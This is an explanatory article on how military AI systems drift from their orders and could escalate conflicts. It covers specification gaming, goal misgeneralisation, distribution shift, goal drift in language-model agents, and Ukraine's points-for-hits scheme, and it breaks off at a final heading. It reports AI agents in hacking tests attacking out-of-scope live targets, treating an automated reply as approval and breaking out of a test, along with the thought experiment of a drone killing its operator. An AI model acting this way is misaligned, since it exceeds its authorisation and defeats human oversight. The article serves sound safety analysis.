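# Loss of human control over military AI systems: how subsystems drift from their orders and how that could escalate a conflict

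## What control of a military system means, and what it means to lose it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, recognise targets, intercept missiles and draft plans, and are connecting these subsystems into networks that act faster than people can follow. Commanders lose control of such a system when they can no longer predict, direct or stop what it does, whether for seconds or permanently. This can happen even if the system has no aims of its own. The result could be as limited as a single drone hitting the wrong building after its radio link fails, or as serious as a flash war, a hypothetical conflict that automated responses start or widen before people can intervene.

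### From an order to an engagement

Soldiers usually mean authority when they speak of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a military definition of control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, together with the responsibility for carrying out orders. Authority is not enough to control a machine, because a commander may have every right to give a drone new orders but no way of getting them to it. The paper itself defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

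A commander's goal is translated several times before a weapon fires. Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep enemy supplies from crossing a river overnight. This purpose is the commander's intent, and it includes unstated limits, such as leaving the bridge fit for the brigade's own advance next week. Rules of engagement set when, and against whom, the force may fire. Staff officers turn the intent and the rules into mission parameters for a drone: a search area, a time window, a list of vehicle types, and an instruction for what to do if contact drops. In flight, the drone's software compares the camera image with stored examples and produces a sensor reading of "truck" or "no truck", and the engagement follows from that reading.

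Each translation loses more of the purpose. A drone has only coordinates and categories, so it can't debate what an intent means, as officers can. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the AI in today's drones as a computing system that matches camera images against uploaded examples and adjusts the engine or control surfaces to fly at the match. He says it does not understand the situation as an operator does. A limit affects the flight only if someone has turned it into a parameter.

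The last steps form a loop in which the system senses, decides, acts and senses again until it reaches the goal. Chin and colleagues list four conditions of control: a working loop, the ability to set and change goals, enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings bring, and subsystems whose own goals serve the higher one. These conditions can conflict. Confining a drone to one road prevents it from hitting a market two kilometres away, but also from following a convoy that turns off.

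### Where the person stands

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in its coverage of the November 2026 treaty talks in Geneva. Such a weapon does not have to use AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose signals match those in its library.

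A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action, and a person approves them. A well-known example is Lavender, an Israeli software system. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for officers to approve as targets. The Israeli military disputed that account and said the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

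Three phrases describe the person's position:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper chooses the target and releases the weapon.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles unless a sailor halts it.
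- With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The original Harpy is in this position from launch.

People can be in the loop when a weapon's target is chosen and out of it for the last seconds of the same flight. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a small Ukrainian quadcopter, the Bumblebee, attacking a warehouse near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee's navigator confirmed the building by checking the camera image against a digital map, and the pilot then flipped a switch that handed the flight to the software. Near the ground, the drone lost contact with the pilot and navigator, but it kept the warehouse in frame and hit the outer wall.

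US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require any of the three positions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee control either, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias).

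### When control is lost

Three tests follow from the definition: whether commanders can predict what the system will do precisely enough to plan around it, whether they can direct it by changing its target or bounds after launch, and whether they can stop it in time to affect the outcome.

A system can fail one of these tests and still be under control. Gunners cannot redirect or recall an artillery shell, but they control their fire because they can predict closely where the shell will land. The three abilities can partly substitute for one another. A weapon that searches for its own targets is harder to predict, so its commander depends more on being able to redirect it or call it off. If the communications link then fails, the commander has only the limits set before launch. Control is lost when the ability the plan relied on fails and neither of the others makes up for it.

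Losses of control also differ in how long they last. Chin and colleagues use the example of a truck that skids on a wet road. The driver may recover and still arrive, or the skid may end in a fatal crash. They cite work by Stix and colleagues that sorts losses of control by severity and persistence. In war, even a brief loss can be severe. An interceptor battery might be beyond its crew's control for four seconds and destroy a friendly aircraft in that time.

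It also matters whose control is in question, and at what level. A brigade can lose control of one drone and still control the battle, but not if it loses control of too many. Similarly, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because the iceberg opened five.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control much more broadly than the three tests, which concern only whether a commander still controls their own system. Under the broader definition, a deadlocked parliament has lost some control, and so has the owner of a heater too weak for a blizzard. Applied to war without adjustment, that definition would make almost every failed attack a loss of control, since enemies try to frustrate each other's goals.

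Human disobedience is different because a person is still in control. A soldier who fires against orders has made a choice, and a court can punish it. Chin and colleagues treat a delivery driver who steals his cargo as a case of misaligned goals, in which the company loses control and the driver keeps it. When software departs from an order, there may be no person who still has control.

Delegation also differs from loss of control, although the two can look the same from outside. A captain who switches the guns to automatic because missiles arrive faster than sailors can judge them gives up individual firing decisions to avoid losing the ship. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to steer the flock without directing each sheep. Delegation becomes loss of control when the system acts beyond what the captain delegated, or when the captain cannot take the decision back.

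Finally, much of the AI safety literature uses "loss of control" to mean takeover by a system with its own aims. Chin and colleagues answer that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. Their view is the more useful starting point for weapons already in service, since a jammed drone with a faulty recognition model can kill the wrong people without any plan of its own.

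### Four sources of departure from orders

Some systems follow their instructions exactly, but the instructions set the wrong objective. Chin and colleagues imagine a company that pays drivers a bonus for parcels delivered but measures deliveries by barcode scans at the address, so a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Similarly, a military system can be given confirmed hits as a proxy objective for military advantage.

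A system with a sound objective can still fail if it misinterprets its surroundings. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

Operators can lose their link to a weapon even without enemy interference. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying a Business Insider report of August 2026, describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. When the drone dives steeply just before impact, its antenna can lose its line of sight to the satellite.

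Enemy interference covers jamming, false signals and intrusion into the software. It also covers attacks in overwhelming numbers, since a missile defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.

The four often occur together. An expert interviewed by UNN described a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, suffers a system error on the way and begins to act against its purpose, threatening friendly troops or civilians. He presented this as a possibility and cited no actual case.

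### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

How an opponent interprets such an error depends on which limits it crosses. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, draws on the strategist Richard Smoke's idea that escalation means crossing a limit both sides had recognised, however small the act. Escalation can be vertical, making the fighting more intense, or horizontal, widening it to new places or means.

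Escalation is deliberate when the side taking a step knows that its opponent will see it as escalation. For example, on 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli leaders judged that this alone would not deter further flights, so they ordered strikes on the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the exchange.

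Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a step that it does not consider escalatory but its opponent does. In 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guard destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Soufan Center, whose interpretation the paper in The Forge follows, Iranian decision-makers expected the loss of an uncrewed aircraft to change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. The incident is only a probable case of inadvertent escalation, because outsiders inferred what Iran's leaders expected.

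Accidental escalation is a step that no responsible commander ordered or wanted. The usual example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter on 3 July 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The example fits only loosely, because the captain did order the launch, although nobody wanted to destroy an airliner. The Forge's paper attributes the misidentification to the ship's automated Aegis combat system, but the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread its data. Iranian leaders called the attack deliberate, but the Iran-Iraq War did not grow, and Iran accepted the UN's ceasefire terms within the month.

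All three labels describe the intent behind an action, but the opponent sees only the action. Loss of control leads most directly to accidental escalation, but a government that mistakes the accident for an attack can also respond deliberately.

### Autonomy in use in late 2026

The best-documented use is terminal guidance in Ukraine, which soldiers call target lock. A person finds and marks the target, and software keeps the drone on it if the link fails. According to UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have this function and that some can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. He said that everything now in the field largely keeps a human in the loop. Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to manufacturer's documents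 cited by VTC News, though drones fully piloted by humans remained numerous and caused most of the casualties.

Some uses go further. Ukraine said that in its June 2025 Spiderweb operation against Russian airbases, drones that lost their signal used AI to help them continue along planned routes, and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. A later test with ground robots automated only driving. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade tested the robots' autonomous navigation on a combat mission, and calls this a world first.

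Automatic air defence is decades old. Automated target nomination is newer, and the public evidence on it comes largely from journalists. The Forge's paper cites Abraham for error rates of up to 10 per cent, with human supervisors missing many of the errors.

The strongest recent claim about weapons that choose their own targets concerns Russia's attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, which involved 29 jet-powered drones and killed nine people. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that one jamming system blocked the drones' satellite navigation and another cut their radio control, so they struck essentially "anywhere" using their onboard guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also reports autonomous guidance in the attack and says some Russian designs can find,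 select and strike targets without an operator, using computer boards that cost about $100.

Even if Beskrestnov is right, Russian commanders may not have lost control. They may have expected the jamming and accepted whatever targets the drones found. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city as a test range to calibrate its drones' guidance. That would be reckless delegation. We would need the orders and the drones' settings to distinguish it from loss of control, and neither is public.

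Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an attack. Sometimes it does not even establish which weapon was used. After a daylight raid in March 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified wreckage in central Kyiv as an AI-equipped Lancet, a Russian attack drone, and Mediafax's *Mister. O dronă care nu putea fi lansată din Rusia și Belarus* repeated the claim that it had selected its target without an operator. Actualno's *Какъв тест направи Русия днес с удара си срещу Киев* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov replied almost at once that a Lancet cannot fly as far as Kyiv, and that larger drones had most likely dropped the debris there as disinformation.

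## How a single system departs from its orders

A subsystem can depart from its orders even when its radio link works and nobody has tampered with its software. Engineers may have given it a proxy objective that omits something the commander cares about. Training may have produced a goal that matches the order only under training conditions, or the battlefield may look different from the training data. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks through software tools) may interpret a written order in a way its author did not intend, or stop following it during a long task.

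### A proxy objective that leaves something out

Suppose a commander wants an interceptor battery to protect an airbase. Protection is hard to measure, so the engineers score the software on something a computer can count, such as the share of incoming tracks destroyed, and adjust it until the score is high. Anything the score omits has no effect on the adjustment. A friendly aircraft returning with a broken transponder looks like another incoming track, and shooting it down raises the score unless the engineers included a penalty for it.

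*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes what AI researchers call specification gaming, in which a system finds unexpected ways to maximise its objective that technically satisfy the instructions but violate the intention behind them. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives a harmless example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023). A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell so it would never lose.

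The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

Engineers can add a missing penalty once they notice the omission, but listing every omission beforehand is much harder because a commander's intent includes limits that nobody thought to state. Reward schemes for military units and arms firms can fail in the same way.

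### A firing threshold with the wrong costs

A decision rule can be mathematically correct and still give a result the commander would reject. Suppose the battery's software estimates the probability *p* that a contact is a real attack. The loss is c_FP for firing at a harmless contact, c_FN for failing to fire at a real attack, and zero for a correct decision.

The contact is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Firing is the cheaper choice when *p* × c_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × c_FP, which rearranges to:

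*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The table applies this rule to one contact, with *p* = 0.30, under two settings.

| | Local costs only | Risk of war included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false engagement | 1 | 90 |
| Cost of a missed attack | 9 | 9 |
| Firing threshold | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Expected cost of firing | 0.7 | 63 |
| Expected cost of holding fire | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Decision | Fire | Hold fire |

The software attacks the contact only under the first setting. The sensor reading and the probability estimate are the same in both columns, and nothing has malfunctioned. If the battery met 100 such contacts under the first setting, it would fire at all of them, and about 70 would be harmless.

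Even a small chance of war can raise the expected harm of a false engagement from 1 to 90. Suppose each false engagement has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a war whose harm would be 89,000 on the same scale. That adds 89 to the original 1. A much smaller increase would change the decision for this contact, since the threshold is about 3.9.

The engineers who set the costs may know what an interceptor and an airbase are worth but have no estimate of how a neighbouring government would react to a destroyed airliner. The right costs also change. A setting that suits a battery under nightly bombardment becomes dangerous if the army moves the battery to a quiet border without updating the setting.

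A higher threshold increases the risk to the base. At 0.91, the battery would let through a contact that had a 90 per cent chance of being an attack. Commanders therefore cannot solve the problem by always choosing the more cautious setting. Someone has to decide how much risk to the base is acceptable to reduce the risk of war, and that is a political decision even when it is set in the software as a single number.

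### A goal that matched the order only in training

Software can also learn the wrong goal when engineers reward exactly the right thing. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, training does not favour the intended one. The difference appears only when conditions change so that the two goals call for different actions. Software that learned the wrong goal then pursues it competently, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

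In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one of the standard demonstrations, Langosco and colleagues trained software to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the software still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

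Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a different case the same year, in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their software had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so alongside an expert partner that always followed that order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the software still followed it, despite repeated penalties.

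A similar fault in a military system might involve a drone that escorts a crewed aircraft. If the crewed aircraft flew the authorised route in every exercise, "stay on the route" and "follow the crewed aircraft" would earn the same reward. If the crewed aircraft were later damaged and turned towards a neutral country's border, a drone that had learned the second rule would leave the route and follow it.

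These experiments used games and small models, so we can't infer from them how often a weapon would fail in this way. But they show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behavior. The CoinRun remedy is also limited because engineers can only vary the features they suspect will matter.

### Conditions missing from the training data

A system with the right goal can still fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. A target-recognition model learns which patterns in its training images go with "tank" or "truck". When the light, terrain or viewing angle changes, those patterns may disappear or turn up on other objects. The model still produces a label and a confidence score, and the score may not fall.

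*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness as an often rapid decline in performance outside the training conditions. Even a change that a person would consider irrelevant can cause it. In one scenario, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious one, engineers train a system on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning could then weaken its performance in the tropics, even though the original training covered them. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than results from field trials.

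US Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles, Defense One reported in 2021. The program first worked with images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson's figures are rough, and the underlying data are not public.

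Overconfidence of that size would make a system fire when it shouldn't, even with a well-chosen firing threshold. Suppose a false engagement does 27 units of harm and a missed attack does 9. The system should then fire only if the probability of a real attack is above 0.75. Software that reports a probability of 0.90 will fire, but if such reports are right only a quarter of the time, it should hold fire.

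In war, the enemy also tries to make conditions unfamiliar. Scharre describes a test of this in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot to detect approaching people by having Marines walk around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one disguised himself as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box that a human sentry would probably have noticed.

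Jamming can have the same effect less visibly. It may fill a radar picture with false returns, or block satellite navigation so that a drone has to navigate by stored satellite maps. If snow or shelling has changed the ground since the satellite photographed it, the drone may search the wrong street. Even if its recognition model works perfectly, the drone could then select a truck that the commander never meant to attack.

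### An order that the agent reads differently

A written order leaves an AI agent more room for interpretation than a list of coordinates leaves a drone. The agent receives the order as text, along with its developer's standing instructions. It produces an action, such as a search or a command to another program, and software adds the result to the text. The agent then produces its next action from the longer text. At each step it has to fill in whatever the order doesn't specify.

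Suppose a staff officer tells a planning agent to "keep air defences in the northern sector offline until dawn". The officer means the radars and launchers. Shutting down a power station that supplies both the air defences and a hospital would also satisfy the wording, and an agent with access to hacking tools might include that in its plan.

The best public evidence comes from civilian models in hacking tests, where the authorised targets are easy to define. In late July 2026, some models in a UK AISI test acted outside the test's scope on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

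According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. UK AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, but it did not tell them explicitly how they could and could not use the connection. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

An order can also rest on a false statement. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which the testers told Claude, the company's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Similarly, a military agent could do real damage while following its orders faithfully if its instructions described an exercise but its commands reached live equipment.

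Clearer wording helps only up to a point. In September 2026 UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three models completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. These attacks were outside the scope of the test:

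| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

UK AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain every case.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A military staff could easily create the same situation by letting an overloaded approval channel return standard answers. The log would then show a request for permission that no officer had considered.

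These rates do not predict what Astra would do in ordinary use, because all the attacks took place in a simulation and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The institute says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have behaved differently because it picked up signs that the environment was simulated. The institute still considers similar behaviour possible outside a simulation. In July, OpenAI's agents had already broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

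OpenAI's tests ranked the models differently. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both findings can be correct, because the tasks differed. A model that behaves well with office files may behave badly when its task is to break into a network. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

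Armed forces do not appear to have published comparable rates for their own agents. The two sets of civilian tests differ so much that applying either to a military headquarters would be a mistake.

### An order that loses its hold over a long task

An agent may interpret an order correctly at first and depart from it later. Researchers call this form of objective drift "goal drift" in language-model agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months of trading, and the agent received new prices and could buy or sell.

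The researchers then pressured each agent to pursue the opposite goal. An agent told to cut emissions might receive emails from dissatisfied investors and news of rivals' profits. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

The drift score is the difference between the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run and the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers ran each setting with 20 different random seeds and averaged the scores.

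All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Messages that presented a change of goal as a way to help someone, such as a pension fund, were more effective than blunt demands.

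A harder test more closely resembles a military operation in phases. The agents had to pursue profit for a time, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back to reducing emissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it held from the profit phase.

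Across the models, drift came more from keeping old investments that conflicted with the goal than from making new ones. A targeting agent with the same weakness might obey an order to stop nominating bridges but leave those it had already nominated on the strike list.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents drifted because the original instruction had become too distant in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone was a poor explanation. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose as the number of these replies increased, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically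 significant.

In another variation, the models continued from each other's records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own work, but it began to do so when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Again, most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. If the effect is real, staff who replace a drifting agent with a better one would also have to clear the record it inherits.

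The four models are old, and the setting was artificial, with two opposed goals and constant pressure. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models because it was already too easy for the best of the four. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), argues that contextual pressure can undermine AI agents' goals.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The most famous account of a military AI departing from its orders describes events that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles but needed a human operator's final approval to attack, according to DefenseScoop. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After the drone was trained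 to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's commands.

Hamilton told the audience that "we were training it in simulation". The Society's published summary, which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on 1 June, called it a "simulated test". The story spread quickly. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the Society added a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment". In Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had conducted any such simulations.

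The thought experiment illustrates a proxy objective well. The imagined designers rewarded the software for destroying missiles but not for obeying when it was refused permission. When they penalised one unwanted action, the software found another with no penalty.

It is much less plausible that a bad score would lead a drone to attack its operator. Software could learn to do this by trial and error only if the simulation let the drone strike its operator and then rewarded the attacks that followed. Scharre told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in reinforcement learning rarely involves a higher-level understanding that leads a system to turn on its controller. More often, the system follows its directions literally or finds a flaw in the reward.

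Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, went further. He did not think it could have happened as described, and said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. His confidence depends on a thorough review, which an army in a hurry may shorten. Whether a system would resist being stopped is a separate question from whether its score is badly designed.

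### Whether narrow weapon software has a goal to lose

Most weapon software has little in common with Hamilton's imaginary drone. A target-lock program makes no long-term plans and usually stays the same between updates. Critics can reasonably object that such software has no goals that could drift, and that we can learn little about it from experiments with game-playing programs and chatbots.

The objection does not apply to proxy objectives, because engineers set the objective when they choose what to count. The firing-threshold example does not require learning, and decades-old air-defence software could make the same mistake. The objection also does not apply to distribution shift, which requires only a model and unfamiliar conditions. The Air Force's missile-recognition program, for example, did not need a goal to assign high confidence to wrong answers.

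Goal misgeneralisation applies more narrowly, to software that learns to choose actions for a reward, such as a program that flies a drone in formation. A model that only labels images can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating tanks with the snow in its training pictures, but in practice such an error is hard to distinguish from distribution shift.

The objection is strongest against misread orders and goal drift over long tasks, which concern language models that help with planning and targeting. An interceptor does not read orders in prose, and a drone on a ten-minute flight has no long record of its own behaviour to copy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public information up to 2024, list two such language models for command work, the American Defense Llama and China's ChatBIT, and describe both as demonstrated but not yet deployed. The most detailed measurements of AI systems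 departing from instructions therefore concern a type of system that armed forces had only begun to try out, and there is much less public test data on the weapons already used in combat.

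## How war economies reward short-term results

When armed forces choose which systems to buy, copy and retrain, they can favour the wrong behaviour even if each weapon's software does what its engineers intended. In a war economy, meaning the production, procurement and reward arrangements a state adopts to sustain a war, they have to choose quickly, so they rely on results they can measure quickly.

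A defence ministry wants military advantage, but that may take months to show, so it counts results that appear sooner, such as destroyed vehicles. It gives money or equipment to the units and suppliers with the highest counts. Other units copy their methods, factories build more of the models they used, and engineers retrain software on the footage they collected. Then the ministry counts again. After several rounds, the force has more of whatever raised the count, whether or not that also brought military advantage. A force can drift from its purpose this way without any individual system changing, if it replaces cautious systems with ones that score higher.

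### Goodhart's law

The weakness in this loop is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. The law, which *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) applies to drone warfare, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of destroyed tanks may be a fair guide to success as long as units choose their targets for other reasons. Once units are rewarded for destroying tanks, a unit can raise its count by hitting an abandoned one.

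The US command in Vietnam had no moving front line to judge progress by, so it counted enemy dead, and officers' careers came to depend on the count. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but recovered only 748 weapons. An internal army inquiry later concluded that civilian casualties might have reached 5,000 to 7,000. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent said units often inflated their body counts.

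### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine checks its counts far more carefully. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). Units earn points for killing or wounding Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment. Each claim needs one recording from the attacking drone as it approaches and another from a second drone that shows the result, because the attacking drone's camera often cuts out before impact. The unit uploads both to DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv check thousands of claims a day and classify each target as hit or destroyed.

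Destroying a tank earns 40 points and damaging one earns 20. A multiple rocket launcher earns up to 50. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as much as killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

The points go to the unit, which spends them on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online government shop called Brave1 Market. More than 400 units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026). *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (Ukrinform, November 2026) valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million. At that rate, a point is worth about $115, and destroying a tank earns a unit about $4,600 in points.

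The government steers the scheme by changing these prices. A Russian infantryman was at first worth two or three points, depending on the account, then six and later 12. Other changes followed as the war changed:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for Russian personnel, as Russia sent more small assault groups |
| March 2026 | Points for snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence groups, and a multiplier for new ways of using uncrewed systems |
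| April 2026 | A drone operator becomes worth twice as much as an infantryman |
| December 2026 | For short-range air-defence units, a jet-powered attack drone becomes worth five times as much as a propeller-driven one |

Units respond to the point values. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." In *Most points for killing infantry*, an AFP report carried by NDTV, a frontline drone pilot nicknamed Rubik said that everyone was concentrating on soldiers because they earned the most points.

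It is harder to show that the response helps Ukraine win. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports Fedorov's claim that the higher reward for hitting personnel had worked, with more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in March 2026. But Russia's use of small assault groups would have exposed more infantry to drones anyway, so the total does not measure how much the points contributed.

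### Work that earns no points

Shevko reports that the early point values made vehicles so lucrative that some drone teams chased armoured personnel carriers while Russian infantry came dangerously close. The General Staff then raised the points for infantry. By June 2025 Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, was complaining that the system now favoured infantry too heavily. He said a unit could earn 12 points for an infantryman but only 3.2 for a skilled drone operator, and that nobody had an incentive to look for Russian air-defence systems any more. The ministry took another ten months to raise the reward for drone operators above that for infantry.

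Some useful work doesn't produce a video of a strike. Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large Ukrainian charity that equips soldiers, argues in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* that no unit earns points for preventing the Russians from outflanking Pokrovsk. In his view, units now take their priorities from the table of coefficients instead of their commander. Shevko also reports that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left positions exposed. A soldier told the BBC that units wasted time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that others had already disabled.

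Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames such behaviour on a minority of selfish commanders. He described two units that destroyed three vehicles together, and said each commander insisted that the other take credit for a disputed one. A pilot quoted by Asia Times said that competition gets the best equipment to the most effective units. The points supplement central supply, and in mid-2025 many units received only about a fifth of their drones through the scheme. The government has also extended the rewards to tasks that save lives, so evacuating a wounded soldier by ground robot now earns more than hitting an infantry position.

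Fedorenko may be right about the commanders, but the scheme also gives a selfish commander more to gain. The complaints and the praise both come from individual soldiers and volunteers, and there appears to be no public comparison of similar units inside and outside the scheme. The scheme is mainly for people flying drones, so it can show how quickly a large force reorganises around a metric, but not that machines have escaped control.

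### From strike videos to trained models

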